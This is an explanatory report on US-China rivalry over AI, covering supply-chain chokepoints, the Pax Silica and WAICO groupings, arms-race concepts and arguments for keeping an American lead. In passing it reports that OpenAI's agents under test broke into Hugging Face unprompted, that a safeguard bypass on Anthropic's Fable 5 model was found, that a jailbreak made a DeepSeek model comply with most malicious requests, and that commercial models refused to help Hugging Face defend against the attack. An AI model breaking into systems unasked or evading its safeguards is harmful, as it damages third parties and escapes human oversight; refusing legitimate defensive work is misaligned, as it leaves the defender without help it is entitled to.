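# Great-power rivalry over AI: competing blocs, arms-race comparisons and proposals for restraint

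## What the rivalry is about: chips, cloud services and frontier models

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to make the hardware those systems run on, and to supply the countries that can make neither. Since 2022 each government has restricted the other's access to things AI firms need, with the United States mainly restricting chips and China mainly restricting minerals. Each now leads an international grouping, Pax Silica for the United States and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) for China. At the start of December 2026, a trade truce between them is in force and expires on 10 January 2027.

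A chatbot depends on a long chain of suppliers, usually called the AI stack. The bottom layer is minerals and energy, followed by chips, then data centres and cloud services, then models, and finally the applications people use. Some layers are core platforms, which few suppliers control and many others build on. A chokepoint is a step held by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Most of the rivalry is over who controls these platforms and chokepoints.

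### The stack from the bottom up

Chips, motors and fibre-optic cable all need small amounts of unusual metals. China mines many of these, but its position is stronger in refining, which turns ore into material that factories can use. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts China's share of refined supply above 90% for gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths, a family of metals used in products such as strong magnets. China's share of mining is lower, at around 60% for the magnet rare earths, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. A new mine in Australia or Canada therefore does not by itself end dependence on China, because the ore still needs to be refined. Refining outside China has begun to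 grow from a small base, and a new rare-earth mine takes roughly eight years to open.

The fibre-optic cable in AI data centres depends on germanium, which zinc producers recover in very small volumes as a by-product. Germanium is used in the cable's glass cores, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. According to Rhodium Group, China makes about 79% of the world's germanium.

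China is also strong in electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts (GW) of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the capacity projected for the United States. But Huawei's flagship AI system needs about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so with Chinese hardware the figure falls to the equivalent of some 110 GW. Rhodium Group thinks even that would be enough power to match American computing capacity, but China does not have enough good chips to use it.

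The American side is strongest in chips, though it depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the most advanced chips in the United States and pay others to make them. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) gives an estimate that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes 92% of them. That figure rests partly on a 2021 source, so it is safer to read it as "nearly all". TSMC in turn needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies almost all of those. ASML's machines contain American components, and Washington has used this to press the Dutch government into refusing export licences for China. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of that market, and the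 American firm Micron has the rest.

No country, including the United States, can make a leading AI chip alone. The United States has influence over the whole supply chain because the other links are in friendly countries. China has built some advanced production of its own, but TSMC's capacity for more advanced chips is over 11 times what Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for chips one step less advanced. China also made 40% of the world's older, simpler chips in 2025, and robots, cars and power systems use many of them.

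Most users of AI rent computing from cloud companies instead of owning the chips it runs on. Three American firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together took 67% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). The same market researcher's figures for the end of 2025 add up to only 63%, so their share is best described as about two thirds. The American lead is larger in compute suited to AI (the processing power used to train and run models). The United States had about 75% of the world's total, China 15% and the European Union around 5%, according to 2025 estimates that are already old given how fast capacity is growing. Späth concludes that in the near term Europe can hope for "managed dependence" on American cloud firms at most, which means choosing and bargaining over its reliance on them because it cannot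 end it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Since 2023, American companies have made every model that set a new high on the index Rhodium Group uses, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind. China's strength is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers accounted for 41% of model downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, against 31% for American developers. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve many people or none. Still, Rhodium Group rates the two sides as level on models. Models are also probably the weakest chokepoint in the stack, since replacing a data centre full of chips takes years, while many companies already run several models and send each task to the cheapest one that can do it. The American cryptocurrency exchange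 Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by making cheap Chinese models the default for its engineers.

In applications and devices, the top layer of the AI stack, China hopes to win by putting AI to use. Its government wants AI applications, agents and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027, though this target is too vague to check. China starts from a strong position in devices, having accounted for 47% of the world's smartphone exports and 67% of its laptop and tablet exports in 2023.

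### Why control of a layer gives power

A country that buys its chips or models abroad is exposed to later decisions by the supplier or the supplier's government, even if it gets a better product than it could make at home.

Export restrictions can make materials more expensive for foreign manufacturers than for competitors in the exporting country. After China restricted exports, gallium and two of the heavier rare earths came to cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA.

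On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule for monitoring data centres abroad that rent out American AI chips. Chip suppliers should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether they have Chinese owners (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). In five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, American-owned operators must also file monthly reports (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule can apply to chips that an operator installed years ago if it starts renting them to different customers. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

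A supplier's government can also cut buyers off. In 2026 the American company Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users, days after launch, because the discovery of a way around its safeguards had led to export controls on the model. China banned sales of the minerals gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. That ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, but Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes an analyst who stresses that ordinary licensing requirements and a ban on sales to the US military remain in place.

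The threat of US retaliation is often enough to keep other countries from adopting Chinese AI chips. Huawei reportedly tried to place small numbers of its chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. Rhodium Group says the efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash, and that the risk of losing access to US chips strongly deters such countries.

This power is limited, and using it tends to weaken it. The Fable 5 shutdown strengthened calls abroad for AI that no foreign company can switch off, and a downloaded open-weight model meets that requirement. When Hugging Face detected a break-in on its systems in July 2026, it tried to get help from commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked its requests. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to contain the attack, which turned out to come from models that OpenAI, another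 American developer, was testing.

### Arms race, technology race, security dilemma, bloc

Commentators use several words for this contest as if they meant the same thing. They don't, and each one points to a different remedy.

An arms race is a competitive and abnormally fast build-up of weapons by rivals, each reacting to the other. Britain and Germany had one before 1914, when each ordered battleships in response to the other's shipbuilding. A technology race is a competition to be first or furthest ahead in some technology, which need not be a weapon. The United States and Japan competed hard over memory chips in the 1980s while remaining military allies.

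A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. In a standard example, a country builds a missile shield only to protect its cities, but its rival sees that its own missiles may no longer deter anyone, and builds more. This can happen even if neither state wants a war or a lead, so reassurance can help. It does little against a rival that is determined to dominate.

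A technology bloc is a group of states that share core platforms and rules and restrict a rival group's access or influence. The Biden administration set out such a bloc in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes the rule's three groups: close partners with almost unrestricted access to advanced American chips, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia with no access, and a "middle tier", including India, Israel and Poland, that could buy limited quantities. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

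It is hard to say which of these labels fits AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Economists use the term for a technology that many industries adopt, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in those industries. The same AI model can write software, run a warehouse and help fight a war. Späth reports that a Pentagon system built partly on Anthropic's Claude chatbot helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. Models can also gain abilities that their developers did not aim for. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic did not deliberately train its Mythos model on cybersecurity data, yet the model became good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws as its general ability rose. A government that wanted to limit only military AI would have trouble separating it from civilian AI.

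### From October 2022 to Shenzhen

The present phase began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It tightened those rules a year later and extended some of them to other countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. During the tariff war of 2025, it imposed export controls on seven rare earths in April and broader controls in October. On 30 October 2025, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea, under which China paused its latest rare-earth rules for a year and the United States paused the expansion of its export control list, according to The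 Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). They met again in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. In Washington they extended the truce by two months and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports; the White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Commerce Department released its rule on data centres abroad on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. That meeting was warm but brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

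### Five views of the rivalry

People who accept these facts still disagree about what to do. One camp wants the United States to use its chokepoints to protect its lead, on the view that a large enough lead in AI could let its holder dominate everyone else. China's government argues on grounds of sovereignty that no country should be able to switch off another's AI, so models should be open and states should agree on rules at the United Nations. Others object that racing defeats its own purpose, because haste creates the accidents and hostility that each side hoped a lead would protect it from. Some analysts doubt that there is a single race, since the two powers want partly different things and most countries cannot compete at the frontier and may not need to. Many governments hedge by keeping ties with both rivals so as not to depend on either.

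Much of the disagreement is about facts. How long does a lead last, and could it ever become decisive? Do export controls slow China down, or do they mostly lead it to manage without American suppliers? Will the blocs hold when many of their members trade with both sides? Rivals have agreed to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with mixed results, but it is unclear how much of that experience applies to AI, which is also widely used in offices. Any AI agreement would also need a way for each side to verify that the other was complying.

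## The two groupings: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is a series of political declarations on AI supply chains that governments have signed under American leadership. China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Maps that spread online in August 2026 coloured one group's signatories blue and the other's red, as sides in a new Cold War, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) by Azattyq Asia, the Central Asian service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The governments in each group have promised each other much less than the maps suggest.

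### The Pax Silica Declaration

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists these seven as the first signatories. Some news reports named more, apparently because other governments attended the summit that day.

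NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full declaration, which is about a page long. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects at every layer of the stack, from refining minerals to building frontier models. They want to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to pressure them. They agree that it is important to coordinate how they enforce their own rules for keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". They also "seek" to use only trusted networks, cables and data centres that such countries do not control. The passages on state-backed overcapacity and dumping almost certainly refer to China, though the declaration does not name it.

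In return, the signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full AI stack. The text does not entitle anyone to a particular number of chips, and it contains no budget, secretariat, voting procedure or rules for leaving.

Washington seems to have chosen its partners for what they can contribute. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* makes this point, noting that Japan and South Korea manufacture semiconductors, Australia has minerals, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest, and India has engineers. India, Singapore and the Emirates, which had resented their place in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, have now signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

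Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth signatories, according to Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank that hosted Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, that January. The largest expansion came at a second summit in Washington in June 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten new countries signed that week. The Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, had earlier preferred to take part without signing, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member, along with Germany, Argentina, the Philippines and Kazakhstan.

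The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the European Union on 25 June. It had just adopted a package on "technological sovereignty", including a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's semiconductor supply. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the two steps as compatible, on the grounds that international cooperation makes Europe more competitive and so more sovereign.

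Sources disagree on the number of Pax Silica signatories. ITIF gives 25 for August 2026, and a November editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives 26. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from the think tank ORF America, also gives 26, made up of 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. But Azattyq Asia lists Taiwan as an observer, together with Canada and Estonia. The EU also complicates the count because it signed as one party, while Germany, Greece, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands also signed individually. The most exact figure available at the start of December 2026 is about 26.

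### The AI Opportunity Statement and the San Francisco Declaration

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate document from the June summit, has 35 signatories, many more than Pax Silica. News reports often mistakenly give this number as Pax Silica's membership. The statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly about growth. Its signatories support regulation that favours innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to other countries. The statement welcomes both open-source and closed models and contains nothing about keeping technology from anyone.

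On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a smaller group of ten governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the nine earliest Pax Silica signatories and India. The EU, its member states and Kazakhstan did not sign. That may be weak evidence of their views, because the ten signed at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat".

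Most of the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today prints in full, defines what the ten want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or too much economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, communications, energy and digital platforms that AI supply chains rely on, including the data that passes through them. Common definitions are a normal first step towards common controls, since governments must agree on what a technology is before they can jointly restrict it. But the declaration does not list any products or require the ten to restrict them. The ten also could not fully agree on vocabulary. According to a footnote, some of them take "super intelligence", the American term, to mean artificial intelligence.

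The declaration commits the ten to setting up working groups, and the State Department proposed five. They would cover:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- supply-chain cooperation across the stack
- "safe harbors" and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI

The working group on security looks the most likely to produce shared restrictions, but none of the five has published any results.

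Funding has also been slow to arrive. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish from the records it examined how much Congress had approved or the department had paid out. In August the department invited bids for a contract worth up to $50 million to build a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama. The system would compare shipping and customs records, use AI to pick out risky cargo, and let trusted shippers through faster. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmation that anyone had won the contract.

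Bean supports the initiative but sees few tangible results so far. He mentions a training scheme with Stanford University, the Panama project and a planned industrial park in the Philippines that still needs firm agreements with companies. He wanted investment announcements or money from Congress by the first anniversary, in December 2026, to convince partners that Pax Silica would last.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

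China's government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not part of the United Nations. Almost any government could agree to its aims, which are to promote cooperation on AI and its governance and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair.

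RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three specific functions for the organisation: harmonising technical standards, making different AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Standards, which let one company's equipment work with another's, could matter most. If WAICO's members adopted standards based on Chinese products, Chinese suppliers would find it easier to sell to them. There is no sign yet that members have adopted such standards.

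China's announcements leave out much of what would show how strong the organisation will be. Neither the ministry's account nor the report by the state news agency, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions governing bodies, voting rules, membership fees or the number of ratifications needed before the agreement takes effect. Voting rules and funding would show how much control China has. The ministry already calls the 29 "founding members", but states normally have to approve a treaty at home before it binds them, so "signatories" is the safer word until the agreement is in force.

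WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Analysts describe it as a body for developing countries that are outside Western arrangements such as the G7's work on AI, and Beijing presents it as a way to give those countries a voice. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the number of signatories to 37, and The Standard reported the same number in November.

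Each group's membership reflects its leading power's strengths in the AI stack. The countries that lead in advanced chips, lithography and memory have signed up to Pax Silica, with Taiwan at least loosely associated, and none of them has signed the WAICO agreement. WAICO's technical strength comes mainly from China.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political declarations | International organisation founded by treaty |
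| Obligations | None that bind; signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend" | Official announcements give aims but no specific duties |
| Benefits offered | Help with buying American AI products; possible investment and infrastructure projects | A part in setting technical standards; wider access to AI; support for open-source software |
| Conditions of entry | Signing the declaration; Washington looks for trusted partners with something to contribute | Signing the agreement; China says all are welcome |
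| Signatories | 7 in December 2025; 25 in August 2026; about 26 in November 2026 | 29 on 16 July 2026; 37 from 31 July 2026 |
| Overlap | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

### The American warning against joining both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement telling them to choose sides. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the draft rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and contains the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An unnamed US official told Reuters that a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese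 initiative that promotes a competing vision for AI.

This is weaker than a formal rule, because the draft was undated and could still change, and the State Department had not publicly adopted its position by 21 August, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). On 7 September, Azattyq Asia described the letter as still unsent. It also relayed a report that a senior American diplomat, Paul Kapur, had visited Kazakhstan in late August and expressed concern about its membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. So American officials appear to hold this position and to have pressed it on at least one government. But the San Francisco Declaration, which came three months after the leak, does not ban joining other groupings. In October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think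 tank RUSI, still counted Kazakhstan as a signatory of both.

On paper, the two sets of commitments mostly concern different things, since Pax Silica covers supply chains and WAICO covers standards and governance. They could conflict over network equipment. Pax Silica's signatories seek to use only equipment free from the control of countries of concern, and a WAICO standard that favoured Huawei's equipment would put pressure on Kazakhstan to act against that aim. Washington may also worry about sensitive information reaching China through a shared member, though WAICO's published aims do not call for members to hand any over.

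After the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When it launched Pax Silica, the State Department said the initiative was not meant to isolate any country.

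### Are they technology blocs?

A technology bloc has to share platforms and rules as well as restrict its rivals. Pax Silica comes closest on restriction, because its signatories accept that they should coordinate their defences against countries of concern. But the restrictions themselves come from national laws and began long before Pax Silica, so the Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China would remain if Pax Silica ended. WAICO has no announced power to impose restrictions, and China restricts mineral exports under its own law.

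WAICO's membership is open in principle. China "welcomes all parties", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and it is hard to call a grouping a bloc if its main rival could join. Pax Silica is more selective, and American officials want membership to be exclusive, even though the grouping has no binding rules. WAICO has so far let its members join other groupings, although it is a treaty organisation.

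Neither grouping gives its members much of a shared platform. Many Pax Silica countries run their AI on American chips and clouds, but they did so before December 2025, and so do many countries that never signed. Membership adds what the State Department calls "concierge" help with buying American AI products. According to the Atlantic Council, foreign companies appear unable to join the American consortia that will sell complete AI packages abroad under a US export programme, so partners are mostly customers. The Panama cargo system might become a common platform if it spreads, since companies outside it could face slower customs checks. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models without belonging to WAICO, so the organisation cannot offer them as a benefit of membership.

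A country that left either grouping today would probably lose little. Withdrawing its signature from the Pax Silica Declaration would mean giving up some help with purchases and a claim on a fund with no confirmed spending. The more serious risk is angering the US government, which can refuse export licences for advanced chips, though it could do that to a member as well. A state that left WAICO would lose its part in setting standards and perhaps some Chinese goodwill, but it would keep every model it had downloaded.

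By this definition, neither grouping is yet a technology bloc. Pax Silica has the aims of a bloc but can't enforce them, while WAICO looks more like a club for setting standards and sharing technology. Countries stay on the American side mainly because of their need for American chips and US export law. Pax Silica would become a bloc in its own right if Washington made chip licences depend on membership, or if the ten San Francisco signatories adopted a common list of goods to keep from China.

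### The comparison with NATO and the Warsaw Pact

The Standard's editorial likens the two groupings to the Cold War alliances and warns of a "Silicon Curtain" between them. The comparison has some merit, because each grouping formed around a superpower that supplies what most members cannot make for themselves. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub with spokes, in which the United States supplements the common declaration with separate agreements with individual partners. Several early signatories, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, also depend on the United States for their defence, which gives them reasons to go along with Washington beyond those in the declaration.

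Pax Silica and WAICO differ from the Cold War alliances in what their members owe each other. NATO's members promised in 1949 to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and the Soviet Union and its allies made a similar promise in the Warsaw Pact in 1955. Both alliances built joint military commands. Pax Silica does not require its signatories to act if China cuts off another member's gallium, and nothing in WAICO's announced aims would oblige Brazil to help if the United States cut off Indonesia's chips.

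Leaving an alliance was also riskier during the Cold War. When Hungary's government announced in 1956 that it was quitting the Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops overthrew it within days. No country belonged to both alliances, whereas Kazakhstan has signed up with both AI groupings. The members of Pax Silica also still need refined minerals from China, the country they want to depend on less. Some also want to work with China on AI. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke in support of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

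A better Cold War parallel for Pax Silica is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed from about 1950 to 1994 on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty either, but its members met regularly, kept common lists of restricted goods and enforced them through their own laws. Pax Silica could therefore have practical effects without a treaty, though it has not yet produced any lists.

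## The case for keeping an American lead

The people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI range from Trump administration officials to developers who think the technology is advancing too fast. They disagree about what the lead is for, but most of them rely on some or all of these claims:

1. Advanced AI will give great power, perhaps lasting power, to whoever has it first.
2. China will build it whatever the United States does.
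3. An authoritarian government would put it to worse use than democracies would.
4. The United States and its allies are able to stay ahead.
5. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to take time over safety.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, contains a version of all five claims and argues for them in the most detail. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it would gain from several of the policies it recommends.

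### Winning through speed and exports

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that "the United States must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). Broadly, the administration planned to remove rules it thought slowed companies down, help them build data centres faster, and sell American AI abroad.

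Trump signed an order the same day creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages covering the whole AI stack, and the government helps the ones it selects with financing and diplomacy. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said at Hudson Institute in January 2026 that winning meant having the best technology, the largest market share and secure supply chains, and that he wanted American-led systems to be "the global default". A government that builds its services on American chips and clouds will find it expensive to switch, and its payments help fund the next generation of models. Huawei is competing for the same customers. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer when Huawei bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government.

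Anthropic shares some of this concern. It thinks cheap, subsidised Chinese AI could win enough of the world market to outweigh an American lead in model quality. But it is wary of the word "race", because a race has a finish line and this contest may not. Helberg's three goals have no end point either. Exports also carry a risk, because having more American chips in foreign data centres gives Chinese companies more chances to rent them. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule addresses that problem.

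### A crash programme run by the state

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the more drastic proposal of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people, and the Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted less dramatic measures than the name suggests, namely long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies.

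Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government-led effort to keep the American lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, producing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He compared its military value to the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition routed Iraq's army with few losses, and he thought a lead of a year or two could be decisive. He believed private labs guarded their secrets so badly that they would lose the lead to China, and that no start-up should control such a weapon. He expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

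A state project could probably protect secrets better than companies do, and a government could order its own project to stop. But a state project would put superintelligence under the control of whoever held the presidency, and an open bid to build it first would give China a good reason to start its own programme. The Trump administration has preferred to rely on companies. Helberg, a former member of the commission, told the Hudson Institute that even supply-chain projects would be efficient only if private companies ran them.

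### Staying ahead in order to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants to use the American lead to gain time. He gave two reasons for writing the essay. Since the summer, AI had become much better at helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that this could outpace developers' ability to control the results. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

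He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Frontier developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

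Anthropic's CEO set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. He also wanted the United States to extend its lead by withholding chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes him as writing that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

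In November, Amodei called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would include audits and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### How a lead could become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones, but few people think this gap alone would let the United States dominate China. The worry is that the gap could suddenly matter much more if AI took over AI research in the leading country. If progress there became ten times faster, a seven-month lead would contain almost six years of progress at the old speed. The leader might use the resulting systems to find its rival's missile submarines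 and mobile launchers, or to build a missile defence that nothing gets through. A rival that could no longer retaliate would have little choice but to give in.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts the military part of this story. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The defender has the easier task because it needs only a few surviving warheads to destroy several cities. The attacker must therefore find almost every submarine and launcher at about the same time, without a rehearsal. The defender can also add decoys and launchers as the attacker's sensors improve. Even if AI designs new sensors and interceptors quickly, factories still have to make them. Some analysts add that spies could steal the leader's methods before the leader could use them.

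These replies are strong on nuclear weapons, but they apply less well to cyberattacks, spying and economic growth, where a country can lose a great deal and still keep its nuclear deterrent. Anthropic points to its Mythos model, released to selected partners in April 2026, which helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

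An advantage of that kind is real but temporary, because other developers catch up and software makers patch the flaws. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should stop mattering. Paul Triolo, in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review), likewise calls the benefits of reaching AGI first "unspecified". Nobody has shown that a lead in AI would be decisive. A temporary advantage is still a reason to stay ahead, but a crash programme makes sense only if coming second would be nearly impossible to reverse.

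Even a false belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state may be quicker to fire in a crisis if it fears a disarming first strike.

### China's intentions and its use of AI

China's government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and Anthropic points out that China's main industrial programmes began years before the American export controls of 2022. So China would very probably keep building powerful AI if the United States stopped, though Rendall and colleagues think it is not yet racing to build superintelligence.

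A dictatorship needs police, censors and informers, but it may have too few of them or they may refuse orders. Anthropic worries that AI could replace many of them by reading messages and recognising faces. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and China has exported such tools to other autocratic governments.

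China's repression at home is the best-supported part of the case, but it does not show that China would use AI to dominate other countries. An elected government could abuse AI too. Amodei accepts this and has called for civil-liberties laws to prevent it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That DeepSeek model is from 2025, though, and American developers have looked less careful since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

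### How large the lead is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that gap, because American labs often keep their best models to themselves before release.

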